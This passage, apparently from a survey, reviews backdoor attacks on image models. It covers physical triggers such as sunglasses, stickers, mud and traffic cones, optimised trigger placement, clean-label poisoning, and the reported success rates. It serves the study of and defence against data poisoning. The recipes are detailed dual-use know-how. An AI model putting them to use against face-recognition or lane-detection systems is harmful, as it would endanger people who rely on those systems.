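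Their own attack, BadDet+, requires control of training. The attacker adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector still recognises a triggered object:

$$-\log\big(1-\sigma(z-\tau)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the detector's score for the object's true class, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is close to zero when $z$ is well below $\tau$ and keeps growing as $z$ rises above it. Training therefore lowers the true-class score on triggered objects and has little effect on others.

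Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on digitally altered pictures of traffic signs, with half of the training images poisoned. The trigger was a blue square. Its width was a tenth of the object's shorter side, with a minimum of 4 pixels and a maximum of 24. They also tested the detectors on photographs of real signs with a physical trigger. The table gives the percentage of triggered signs that disappeared from the detectors' output.

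| Detector | Digital, fixed position | Digital, random position | Real signs, trained on fixed positions | Real signs, trained on random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8 | 83.7 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 | 89.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 |
| DINO | 97.8 | 92.3 | 85.2 | 76.8 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Attack success was 12 to 34 points lower on real signs than in image files, so digital tests overstate how well these triggers work. Training with the trigger in random positions slightly lowered success in digital tests but slightly raised it on real signs for three of the four detectors. This is a good result for random placement, because the detectors trained on a fixed position were tested with the trigger in that same position, which gave them an advantage.

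BadDet+ can also make a detector give a sign the wrong label. An ordinary success rate can mislead here, because a detector may draw two boxes around one sign, one with the wrong label and one with the correct label. BadDet, an earlier attack that changes only the training data, made Faster R-CNN put the attacker's label on 94 percent of real signs when trained on fixed positions, but the detector also kept the correct label on 99 percent of them. With BadDet+, it put the attacker's label on 90 percent and kept the correct label on 27 percent. The extra control doesn't always help. On YOLOv5, BadDet put the wrong label on 82 percent of real signs and BadDet+ on 68 percent.

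Colour mattered little in these experiments. Dunnett and colleagues replaced the blue square with a green, red, yellow or multi-coloured one. In digital tests with random positions, every alternative worked at least as well as blue, even red and yellow, which can blend into traffic signs. The largest gap was in the disappearance attack on FCOS, where blue succeeded 84 percent of the time and the others 93 to 96 percent.

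Abad and colleagues had found that the colour of a small square made a large difference, but their attacker could poison at most 2 percent of the data, and most of the victim model's layers were frozen. An attacker who controls training and poisons half the images can probably teach a detector to recognise almost any plain colour. The colour comparison used no photographs, so it doesn't show which colour works most reliably in changing light.

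### A mug photographed from several angles

A flat square also changes shape when the camera moves to one side, and a solid object may show a different face. *DETOUR* deals with this by photographing a mug from several angles and pasting the cut-out views into training pictures at random sizes and positions.

The researchers first trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, with an ordinary patch trigger in the top-left corner of 640-pixel pictures, then tested the patch at 144 positions across the frame. The average success rate was only about 4 percent for patches 10 to 40 pixels wide. In another test, alternating between two training positions raised the average from 6 percent to between 17 and 47 percent, depending on the pair. The backdoor still worked best near the training positions.

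The size of the patch also mattered, and shrinking it did more harm than enlarging it. A patch trained at 50 pixels worked 87 percent of the time at that size and about 70 percent at 100 pixels, but less than 10 percent at 10 pixels. For a physical attacker, then, placing the trigger too far from the camera is worse than placing it too close.

With the mug, the researchers tested six goals, including wrong labels, missing objects and objects that aren't there. BadNets and *DETOUR* both succeeded about 94 percent of the time with a 50-pixel trigger in the top-left corner. Averaged over all positions, BadNets' success rate fell to 21 percent and *DETOUR*'s only to 91 percent. The 21 percent overstates how well BadNets works for most goals, because much of it comes from the two goals that add false objects. When the goal was to label everything "person", BadNets averaged 4 percent and *DETOUR*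 83 percent.

These tests also used pasted images of the mug, apparently from the same set of views as in training, so they don't show how the backdoor would respond to a live camera or an unfamiliar angle. The attacker controlled training and poisoned 30 percent of the data to cause wrong labels and 70 percent to cause missed detections.

In *Dangerous Cloaking*, Ma and colleagues (2022) used natural objects as triggers and tested four detectors on 19 real videos with about 11,800 frames. They report that the backdoor, which hides objects from the detector, still worked well despite movement and changes in distance, angle and lighting, and when the object bent or folded.

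### What a physical trigger has to tolerate

A physical trigger has to keep working when its position, scale and brightness change. Position is the easiest for the attacker to handle, because training with the trigger in many positions removes most of the problem, and some backdoored robot-control models are insensitive to position anyway.

Training can't fully solve the problem of scale, because a distant sticker eventually covers too few pixels for a model to recognise. The attacker needs a large enough object and has to accept that the backdoor won't work beyond a certain distance. Brightness is the least tested of the three. The dimming experiment suggests that a trigger should have strong contrast, so that enough of it remains when it fades.

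These demands favour bold, simple patterns, since a plain square is still recognisable when it is small or slightly blurred, while fine detail disappears sooner. In *BadDet+*, the multi-coloured square noticeably reduced DINO's performance on clean pictures, and Dunnett and colleagues suspect the detector struggled to learn such a complex pattern at low resolution. An optimised pattern may have the same weakness unless the attacker accounts for changes in size and blur when optimising it.

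## Stickers, tape and sunglasses on real faces

Most of the experiments so far pasted the trigger into image files. Wenger and colleagues instead photographed people wearing real objects as triggers, so position, angle and lighting varied naturally in both the training and test images.

The dataset contains 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, taken indoors and outdoors with an ordinary phone. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 photographs and one of seven everyday objects in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, white tape, sunglasses, a bandana, clip-on earrings, an outline temporary tattoo or a filled-in one.

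The attacker in this study can only add photographs with wrong labels. The victim takes a network (VGG16, DenseNet or ResNet50) already trained on a large collection of faces and retrains its last two layers to recognise the ten volunteers. During training, the software randomly flips, rotates and shifts the photographs, including the poisoned ones.

The table gives attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 25 percent, with clean accuracy in brackets. All figures are percentages, averaged over runs with each of the ten volunteers as the target label.

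| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 (98) | 96 (90) | 98 (90) |
| Sunglasses | 100 (100) | 94 (99) | 100 (100) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99 (99) | 95 (92) | 99 (90) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99 (99) | 95 (93) | 99 (90) |
| White tape | 98 (98) | 81 (94) | 95 (97) |
| Bandana | 98 (100) | 98 (94) | 99 (100) |
| Earrings | 69 (92) | 85 (63) | 58 (89) |

Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers, including a plain piece of white tape. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is true for those six on VGG16. But on the other two networks, the dots and tattoos lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 10 points from the 99 to 100 percent that networks without a backdoor scored, and a careful user might notice that drop.

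The earrings were much worse triggers. Even at a poisoning rate of 40 percent, they reached an attack success rate of only 80 percent on VGG16, and clean accuracy fell to 75 percent.

### Why the earrings failed

Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings failed because they hang at the edge of the face. The earrings' size doesn't explain the failure, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well.

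They checked this with class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a network's decision. The network trained with the earring trigger relied on the middle of the face for both clean pictures and pictures with earrings, and made little use of the area where the trigger was.

They then used image editing to move the earring to different distances and angles from the centre of the face, and trained three models for each location. Attack success fell as the earring moved outwards. They also compared three objects on and off the face, moving the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck. The results for ResNet50 and DenseNet are in the *Supplementary Materials for “Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World”*. Each entry shows the attack success rate, in percent, on the face, then off it.

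| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99 → 69 | 98 → 58 | 100 → 86 |
| Bandana | 98 → 72 | 99 → 88 | 98 → 95 |
| Sunglasses | 99 → 81 | 100 → 73 | 95 → 100 |

An earring placed in the middle of the face is as effective a trigger as sunglasses, which is strong evidence that earrings worn on the ears failed because of their location rather than their appearance.

On DenseNet, however, the attack success rate stayed high when the trigger was off the face, and for sunglasses it rose. But clean accuracy fell from 94 to 64 percent for the bandana and from 98 to 82 percent for the sunglasses. Wenger and colleagues think that a network that can't easily detect the trigger learns to link the target label with facial features that happen to appear in the poisoned photographs, and then gives that label to clean pictures that share those features. Consistent with this,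 the network's mistakes on clean pictures tended towards the target label.

This can't account for all of DenseNet's attack success. When the trigger was a bandana at the neck, DenseNet got 36 percent of clean pictures wrong. If every mistake went to the target label, and the volunteers had equal numbers of pictures, about 40 percent of the other nine people's clean pictures would get that label. When they wore the bandana, 95 percent of their pictures did. The network had therefore learned to respond to something in the triggered photographs, but it got so many clean pictures wrong that the attack would probably be noticed.

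### Where the model looks

The best place for a trigger depends on which parts of the picture the model uses. For faces, the best place is the middle of the picture, whereas small squares on handwritten digits worked better in the corners.

A trigger in the corner of an image can work even for faces, as the white squares in *Neural Cleanse* did. But those squares covered the same pixels in every picture, which gives a network a much more consistent signal than an earring that swings, turns and sometimes disappears behind hair.

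Frozen layers may also have made the earrings harder to learn, as they probably did with Abad and colleagues' small squares. Wenger and colleagues didn't train a network from scratch, so their results don't show whether doing so would make the earrings easier to learn.

For an attacker placing a sticker, the task is therefore a better guide than a general rule about corners. But a trigger placed over the features the model uses may hide them, causing some errors even without a backdoor.

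### Pasted objects in training, real ones at test time

Collecting photographs of people wearing a trigger is slow, so Wenger and colleagues tried adding the triggers digitally. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut them out and placed them on clean photographs of the volunteers. This applies the replacement formula with a mask in the shape of the object. They trained networks on these pictures, then tested them on pictures with pasted objects and on pictures of people wearing the real ones.

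The real objects activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. This extends the evidence in BadNets, a single photograph with a Post-it, to more pictures and two more objects.

Other pasted triggers may not carry over to the real world. Sunglasses and bandanas are large and always sit in roughly the same place on a face, so a cut-out can imitate them closely. The attacker also poisoned up to 40 percent of the training set. Later experiments with far fewer poisoned pictures gave much worse results.

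### Blur, compression and noise

A camera may be out of focus, and software may compress the picture before the model receives it. To imitate this, Wenger and colleagues blurred the test pictures, compressed them as JPEG files or added random noise, without changing the training data.

The backdoors mostly kept working when image quality was poor. For the sunglasses and the bandana, attack success stayed high even when the image damage noticeably lowered clean accuracy. For some of the smaller triggers, attack success and clean accuracy fell together. Poor image quality therefore gives little protection, because image damage severe enough to disable the backdoor often also makes the model worse at recognising people.

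*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* reports similar tests on photographs of dogs, in which compression and noise disabled almost all of the invisible triggers it compared. This gives a physical attacker a practical reason to use a visible trigger.

Wenger and colleagues also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana, in a new setting and with a different phone. The backdoor worked on about 95 percent of the faces taken from these videos, so it didn't depend on the original backgrounds or camera.

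### When the wrong object sets off the backdoor

Unlike a strange pattern of pixels, an everyday object used as a trigger is also worn by innocent people. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves, masks and headbands. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50 percent of the time. Existing defences mostly missed the backdoors in this study, but an owner would soon become suspicious of a model that misidentified people in hats.

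The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, with an average false activation rate of 20 percent across the same accessories. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. This was because three of the volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, so the network had learned not to associate glasses alone with the target label. When the researchers retrained the network without those three people, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

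An attacker can create this effect on purpose. Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas, which greatly reduced the false activations but didn't eliminate them. The testers in the IARPA programme used the same method with their polygons.

### How far the results go

Ten people is very few for a face-recognition system, and the same ten appear in the training and test pictures. The photographs are mostly well-lit and taken from the front, so they provide little evidence of how the triggers would work with a camera mounted high on a wall.

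The 25 percent poisoning rate looks unrealistic partly because the dataset is small. Four fifths of the 535 clean photographs went into training, so a quarter of the training set is only about 140 poisoned pictures. An attacker might well be able to add 140 pictures to a large dataset, but they would make up a much smaller share of it.

Wenger and colleagues tested a weaker attacker by mixing their ten volunteers with 65 public figures. The attacker supplied only the volunteers' photographs, a quarter of them poisoned, and the target was one of the public figures. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time. The success rate fell to 85 percent for the dots and 68 percent for white tape, so the simplest triggers lost the most effectiveness when the attacker had less control. In a test with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana still succeeded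 more than 95 percent of the time.

There is less evidence for objects other than faces. In a small test with nine kinds of object, such as mugs and backpacks, a yellow smiley sticker had an attack success rate of about 90 percent. But the clean pictures came from ImageNet, while the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings, so the network could have learned to recognise those surroundings instead of the sticker.

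### Objects that suit the scene

Glasses fit naturally on a face, but a flower pasted at random onto a photograph of a dog looks wrong. *Versatile Backdoor Attack* uses generative models to insert objects that look natural. A language model generates a list of objects that would fit all the classes in the dataset, and an image-editing model adds the chosen object to each picture, adjusting its size, position and lighting to the scene. A third model checks that the object is there and looks plausible, and the editing model repeats the edit if the check fails.

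For 15 dog breeds, the triggers were a red flower and a harness. For 11 kinds of food, they were nuts and a strawberry. The attack used dirty labels.

The researchers tested the triggers in image files, in photographs of printed images, and as real objects in 100 new photographs per trigger. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent on an 18-layer ResNet, the red flower's attack success rate was 96 percent in image files, 98 percent in photographed prints and 65 percent with real flowers. Printing and photographing the images therefore did not weaken this trigger, but replacing the generated flower with a real one did, probably because real flowers, and photographs of them, differ from generated ones.

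More poisoned pictures narrowed the gap. At a poisoning rate of 30 percent, real red flowers worked 89 percent of the time. Across all four objects and both networks in the study, real objects worked 59 to 68 percent of the time at the lowest poisoning rate and 81 to 100 percent at the highest.

A BadNets patch worked on 99.6 percent of the dog pictures in image files but on none of the photographed prints. Li and colleagues had got the same result with prints. The dog-picture test, like theirs, seems to have used few prints, around 40.

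The study also tested face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. Two of the attacks used green glasses, so this test compares ways of inserting an object more directly. With only 1 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Trigger | In image files | Worn by real people |
|---|---|---|
| Green glasses, blended in | 91.3 | 63.3 |
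| Green glasses, generated | 91.1 | 80.5 |
| Bandana, generated | 99.0 | 91.6 |
| Chessboard patch, on paper in the real test | 84.8 | 68.8 |

The two pairs of glasses worked equally well in digital images, but the generated pair worked better on real people. The more varied and realistic the object is in the training images, the less the attack weakens when a real object replaces it.

The researchers also asked 40 people to tell pictures with a generated harness from real photographs of dogs in harnesses. The participants were wrong 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. This tested only whether the pictures looked real, so someone who checks the labels could still notice that a picture of one breed is labelled as another.

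### Physical triggers with correct labels

Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) removed both clues in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*. Their poisoned pictures have correct labels and don't visibly contain the trigger. The attacker makes faint changes to a few pictures of the target class, and later an ordinary object such as a tennis ball activates the backdoor, but only for one source class. For example, sunglasses might let one employee pass as the company's chief executive, but should not do so for other people.

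The attacker chooses the changes so that training on the altered pictures has nearly the same effect as training on mislabelled photographs of the real object. In the most successful version, the attacker minimises

$$1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{altered}},\,g_{\text{object}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{altered}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{object}}\rVert}$$

where $g_{\text{altered}}$ is the gradient that the altered pictures produce in training, and $g_{\text{object}}$ is the gradient that mislabelled photographs of the object would produce. The fraction measures how closely the two directions agree, so the expression is zero when both would push the model's weights the same way. The attacker is therefore optimising the poisoned pictures. The trigger itself remains an ordinary object.

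Dao and colleagues tested this on 100 people and 46 kinds of animal, poisoning 26 to 30 pictures, or less than 0.3 percent of the training set. They compared it with two dirty-label attacks, one using pasted images of the object and the other using real photographs of it. Each entry gives the attack success rate, in percent, first when the victim retrained only the last layer and then for the whole network.

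| Object | Pasted, wrong labels | Photographed, wrong labels | Faint changes, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 73 / 17 | 99 / 100 | 95 / 99 |
| Fake beard | 86 / 60 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Tennis ball | 73 / 27 | 90 / 73 | 95 / 75 |
| Phone | 35 / 1 | 78 / 56 | 87 / 62 |

On faces, the correct-label attack did about as well as the attack with mislabelled photographs. It did slightly better on animals, where the object's size and position varied more. Some of these differences, such as the two points for the tennis ball when the whole network was retrained, are small compared with the variation between runs.

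The success rate of pasted sunglasses fell to 17 percent here, although they had worked well for Wenger and colleagues. This is most likely because the poisoning rate was over a hundred times lower than the highest rate in that earlier work. Real photographs still succeeded at the same low rate, so a few varied examples can be enough even when a few copies of one cut-out are not. Dao and colleagues argue that the network memorises the pasted image instead of learning to recognise the object in general.

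Simply adding correctly labelled photographs of the target person in sunglasses did not work in this experiment. But it can work if the target already wears similar glasses in much of the dataset, as Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier study, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*. They chose a target who wore black glasses in most of the training photographs. Without poisoning, the model gave that person's name to 26 percent of the pictures of another volunteer in sunglasses. Adding 12 photographs of the target in sunglasses raised the figure to 75 percent.

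The earlier study also complicates the explanation based on location. It compared seven objects on two pairs of people, and earrings again did poorly, succeeding 11 and 2 percent of the time. But a headband, which the researchers counted as on the face, did no better, at 8 and 0 percent. A hat, which they counted as off the face, succeeded 63 percent of the time on one pair and 20 percent on the other. A small sticker succeeded 0 percent of the time on the first pair and 65 percent on the second. The researchers suggest that a trigger works best when it resembles something in the target's own photographs or hides features that identify the source person.

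The correct-label attack depends heavily on the attacker knowing the victim's type of network. With the tennis ball, poison made for an 18-layer ResNet succeeded 82 percent of the time on that network but less than 1 percent on three others. Preparing the poison on all four types together raised the rates to between 87 and 94 percent on three of them and to 37 percent on the fourth, a small vision transformer. The victim's type was always among the four, so this doesn't show that the poison would work on a type the attacker hadn't included.

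## Choosing location and pixel values by optimisation

The attacker in Dao and colleagues' work optimised the poisoned pictures but not the trigger. An attacker can also optimise the trigger by searching for the mask $m$ and pattern $p$ that give the most reliable backdoor.

### A search with a training run inside it

A good trigger is one that a model obeys after training on pictures that contain it. If $x'$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger in it, the attacker's problem is

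$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_{x\in V}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x'),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{m'}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'_j),\,y_t\big)$$

with a limit on how many pixels the mask may cover. $V$ is a set of pictures that the attacker keeps for testing triggers, and $m'$ is the number of poisoned pictures. The right-hand side is the two-part training loss from earlier, which the victim minimises. A problem like this, with one minimisation inside another, is called bilevel. Cinà and colleagues add the loss on clean pictures to the outer part, so that the search also avoids triggers that damage clean accuracy.

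Every candidate trigger leads to a different trained model, so scoring one exactly takes a full training run. In one experiment described below, the victim trains for 100 passes through the data and the search for a trigger takes 200 steps. Solving the bilevel problem by retraining at every step would take at least 200 training runs, or 20,000 passes.

Using gradients takes just as much computation. To find out whether a pixel should be brighter, the attacker has to trace the change's effect on the final weights through every step of training. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), an attack that hides the trigger from the training set, treats this calculation as intractable for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues describe methods that perform it, but judge them too demanding for deep networks.

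Most attackers therefore replace the inner problem with a surrogate model. They train one model on clean data, freeze its weights $\theta_s$, and solve

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_{x\in V}\ell\big(f_{\theta_s}(x'),\,y_t\big).$$

This takes a single training run and produces a universal adversarial perturbation aimed at the target label, which Li and colleagues use as their example of an optimised trigger. The attacker hopes that a pattern that already shifts a clean model's predictions towards the target label will also be easy to learn as a trigger for it.

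Other attacks use a surrogate differently. In *LADDER* (2024), the attacker solves a shortened version of the inner problem for each candidate trigger by poisoning some data with it, retraining the surrogate for a few passes and measuring the result. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) uses a frozen public model as the surrogate. Its trigger moves pictures of every class into a small region near the boundaries between classes, where clean pictures are rare, instead of towards the target class. This choice is broadly in line with the theory above.

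### Why location is harder than colour

The attacker can use gradients to choose a patch's pixel values because those values can change gradually. Gradients are less useful for choosing its location, because the mask either covers a pixel or doesn't. The gradient at the patch's current position doesn't reliably predict the effect of moving the patch ten pixels to the left.

The attacker can try every position of a small solid patch on a surrogate model, since a 3 by 3 square fits into a 32 by 32 picture in only 900 places. But if the trigger can be any 100 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, there are more than $10^{140}$ possible masks.

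One solution is to fix the location and optimise only the pixel values, as *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) does when it looks for triggers as a way of checking networks. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), an attack on models that label every pixel in a scene, starts from a list of preset sizes and positions. It gives each option a probability, adjusts the probabilities using gradients from a surrogate model, then keeps the most probable option.

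*LADDER* uses an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. It maintains a population of triggers, swaps parts between them, changes them at random and keeps the triggers that score best. However, it places its triggers in frequency bands instead of regions of the image. Changing one frequency alters pixels across the image, so nobody could make such a trigger as a sticker.

### Mud and traffic cones on the road

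Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) optimised location separately from appearance in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. A lane detector predicts which lanes exist and where their edges run from a picture of the road. The attacker wanted the predicted lanes to disappear, shift sideways by 60 pixels or rotate by 9 degrees whenever a patch of mud or a traffic cone was on the road.

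To choose a location, Liao and colleagues took a clean surrogate with the same architecture as the victim's model and computed a gradient map:

$$M(i,j)=\sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,j,k}}\right|$$

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, this adds up how strongly the loss $L$ responds to a small change in each colour channel $k$. To make lanes disappear, the attacker uses the loss for predicting whether a lane exists, and to move them, the loss for their position. A sliding window over the road gave 100 to 400 candidate places, and the attacker chose the one with the strongest response. An image-generating model then painted the mud or cone there. The location differs from picture to picture, so the trigger isn't static.

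The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for mud on CULane, a large set of road photographs. Ten percent of the training pictures were poisoned. The white square was 30 by 30 pixels and always in the bottom-right corner.

| Detector and goal | White square | Mud, random place | Mud, gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT, disappear | 49.3 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| LaneATT, rotate | 43.4 | 70.2 | 73.5 |
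| LaneATT, shift | 47.4 | 68.5 | 74.2 |
| RESA, disappear | 71.1 | 74.2 | 78.2 |
| RESA, rotate | 58.7 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| RESA, shift | 69.1 | 69.4 | 76.9 |

The map improved every result, by 3.2 points on average for LaneATT and 6.1 for RESA. On LaneATT, though, randomly placed mud already had most of the advantage over the white square. That mud was on the road instead of in the corner, varied from picture to picture, and could fill an area of 40 by 40 pixels, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Size certainly mattered, since success on the LaneATT shift attack fell from 74 to 32 percent when Liao and colleagues shrank the painted area from 40 to 10 pixels across.

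The gain on RESA is more impressive than it looks, because the map brought the shift attack close to its practical limit. The backdoored RESA detector located only 77.4 percent of lane points correctly on clean pictures, so it was unlikely to place many more than that where the attacker wanted them.

The map helps much less when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. For the shift attack on RESA, the success rate was 76.86 percent with RESA's own map, 71.49 percent with LaneATT's map and 69.37 percent with random placement. LaneATT's map gave a little over a quarter of the improvement over random placement that RESA's own map gave. Liao and colleagues consider this a degree of transfer, but they report no range for these figures, and the two-point difference between LaneATT's map and random placement could easily be chance.

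They also argue that a well-placed trigger attracts more of the model's attention. After 100 passes, the trigger region received 47 percent of the gradient response with their placement and 44 percent with random placement. This is weak support, because they had chosen the region for its strong gradient, and the figure for clean pictures was already 42 percent.

Liao and colleagues tested real mud and cones, which are easy to put on a road, on closed roads by day and by night. The cones shifted the lanes in 57 percent of 100 pictures, and the mud did so in 62 percent of 50 pictures. The cones stood in various places, and no test compared a location chosen by the map with a random one. The results therefore show that the trigger works outside image files, but not that optimising its location helps there. An optimal location is also hard to maintain, because the cone moves through the picture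 as the car approaches.

Location doesn't always matter. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that remained effective in all 24 combinations of six placements and four patch sizes, from 15 to 30 pixels. Abad and colleagues tested a grid of positions on CIFAR-10 and also found that position made little difference once the square was large enough.

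### The centre, when training crops at random

In one setting, the best location can be calculated from geometry, without a surrogate model. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied contrastive learning, which trains a model on pictures without labels. The software takes two random crops of a picture and trains the model to represent them similarly, and to represent different pictures differently. Someone later trains a classifier on these representations.

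With no labels to change, the attacker builds an image from two halves. One shows the target class, for example a dog, and the other shows something unrelated with the trigger on it. If one crop contains the trigger and the other contains part of the dog, training pulls their representations together. The attacker wants this to happen as often as possible, so the crop on the trigger's side should contain the whole trigger and stay within its half.

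Suppose the trigger's half is a square of side $r$, the trigger has side $e$, and the crop has side $s$. Let $a$ be the distance from the left edge of the half to the left edge of the trigger, and $t$ the distance to the left edge of the crop. The crop stays inside the half if

$$0\le t\le r-s$$

and contains the full width of the trigger if

$$a+e-s\le t\le a.$$

The first interval has length $r-s$ and the second has length $s-e$, so their overlap can't be longer than the shorter of the two. When the trigger is in the centre, $a=(r-e)/2$ and both intervals have midpoint $(r-s)/2$. The shorter one then lies inside the longer one, which gives the largest possible overlap for every crop size. The same argument applies vertically.

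For example, in a half 100 pixels wide with a trigger 20 pixels wide, a crop of 50 pixels can start at 51 positions in each direction. If the trigger is in the centre, 31 of these positions cover it, so the probability that the crop contains the trigger is $(31/51)^2$, or 37 percent. If the trigger is in the corner, only one position in each direction covers it, and the probability is about 0.04 percent. The table gives the probability, in percent, for three crop sizes, counting only crops that stay inside the half.

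| Crop size | Centre | 10 pixels off centre, both ways | 10 pixels from the corner, both ways | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 37 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 100 | 57 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 | 27 | 0.2 |

Only the centre is best for every crop size, which matters because the attacker can't choose the crop size. Chen, Gui and colleagues state that any move away from the centre makes things worse for every crop size. This is slightly too strong, because the table shows that a small move doesn't make things worse when the crop is small or large.

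On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, about 650 poisoned pictures (0.5 percent) gave attack success rates of 65 to 97 percent with four contrastive learning methods. An earlier attack that pasted the trigger onto pictures of the target class reached 34 to 70 percent. The main experiments vary the trigger's size but not its position within its half, so the gain can only be attributed to the design as a whole. A defence test gives better evidence that cropping matters. When the researchers required each crop to cover at least 80 percent of the picture, the attack success rate fell from 82 to 0.5 percent, though clean accuracy also fell, from 66 to 43 percent.

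The result is about how often a trigger survives cropping, the problem Turner and colleagues had with their corner pattern. It doesn't identify which part of a scene is most informative to a model, and it doesn't apply to training without large random crops.

The triggers were small squares of random colours, which anyone could print. Random cropping also varies a trigger's position and size, which should help it work in front of a real camera. But Chen, Gui and colleagues tested their triggers only in image files.

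### Choosing positions and values together

Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, optimised the trigger's location and pixel values under one objective. They wanted a trigger that changes few pixels, like a patch, and changes each only slightly, like faint noise over the whole picture. Their attacker can add mislabelled pictures to the training data but doesn't control training.

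The trigger is a list of changes $t$ that the attacker adds to the picture. Using a clean surrogate with weights $\theta_s$, the problem is

$$\min_{t}\;\sum_{x\in V}\ell\big(f_{\theta_s}(x+t),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert t\rVert_0\le k,\quad \lVert t\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The first limit allows at most $k$ pixels to change, and the second allows no value to change by more than $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, $k$ was 100 out of 1,024 pixels and $\epsilon$ was 8 levels out of 255. For a set of face photographs 128 pixels wide, $k$ was 1,600 out of 16,384, which is the same share.

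The limit on the number of pixels is what selects the location. The search starts with no changes at all and alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every position in the picture, and select the $k$ positions where it is largest. These form the mask $m$.
2. Move the values in the direction that lowers the loss, cut off any change beyond $\epsilon$, and set everything outside the mask back to zero:

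$$t\leftarrow m\odot \mathrm{clip}\big(t-0.2\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_t),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big)$$

Suppose four positions have gradients of $-6$, $1$, $3$ and $-0.5$, and $k=2$. The mask selects the first and third. Each step is a fifth of the 8-level limit, so the first value rises by 1.6 levels and the third falls by 1.6.

The search updates the values 200 times but chooses new positions only at every fifth update, for stability. Five steps of 1.6 levels add up to 8, so a newly selected pixel can just reach the limit before the search chooses positions again. Gao and colleagues prove that selecting the largest gradients is the best choice when the trigger starts from zero. For later selections, it is a reasonable rule of thumb that may miss a better combination of pixels.

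They compared the result with a fixed BadNets patch and two weaker versions of their own trigger, one with random positions and values and the other with random positions and optimised values. All attacks poisoned 1 percent of the training data. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Faces, ResNet-18 | Faces, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
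| Fixed patch | 100 | 100 | 93.7 | 98.4 |
| Random positions, random values | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Random positions, optimised values | 88.5 | 66.4 | 27.8 | 41.7 |
| Both optimised | 97.6 | 91.2 | 96.2 | 96.4 |

This is good evidence that location matters when a trigger has to be faint. On CIFAR-10, optimising the values alone produced a fairly effective attack, and choosing the positions as well added 9 to 25 points. On faces, choosing the positions added 55 to 68 points.

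Gao and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the larger pictures. Differences in training may also contribute. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 100 passes, while the face networks started from weights learned on ImageNet and trained for 30 passes at a low learning rate. If a network changes little in training, as when Abad and colleagues froze layers, it helps the attacker to choose pixels the network already responds to.

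The fixed patch still did better in three of the four columns. It was a 3 by 3 black-and-white checkerboard on CIFAR-10 and a white square of 20 by 20 pixels on faces. The attacker gains stealth from optimisation here. When 20 people tried to pick the altered picture out of sets of five, they were right 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The theory of trigger strength helps explain how such a faint trigger can work. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the optimised CIFAR-10 trigger has an L2 norm of at most 0.54, about a fifth that of an opaque 3 by 3 square on mid-grey. It compensates by changing the pixels that most affect the surrogate model. For the aeroplane class, these pixels formed the rough outline of a fuselage and wings.

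Given that resemblance, some of the trigger's success may not be due to a backdoor. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that BLTO, an earlier attack with optimised triggers, produced the target label 80 to 90 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 even in models without a backdoor. Correcting for this reduced its success rate from about 99 percent to between 9 and 18 percent. Gao and colleagues give no such baseline for their trigger. Its success rose with the poisoning rate, which suggests that training on poisoned pictures matters, but a test on clean models would show how much.

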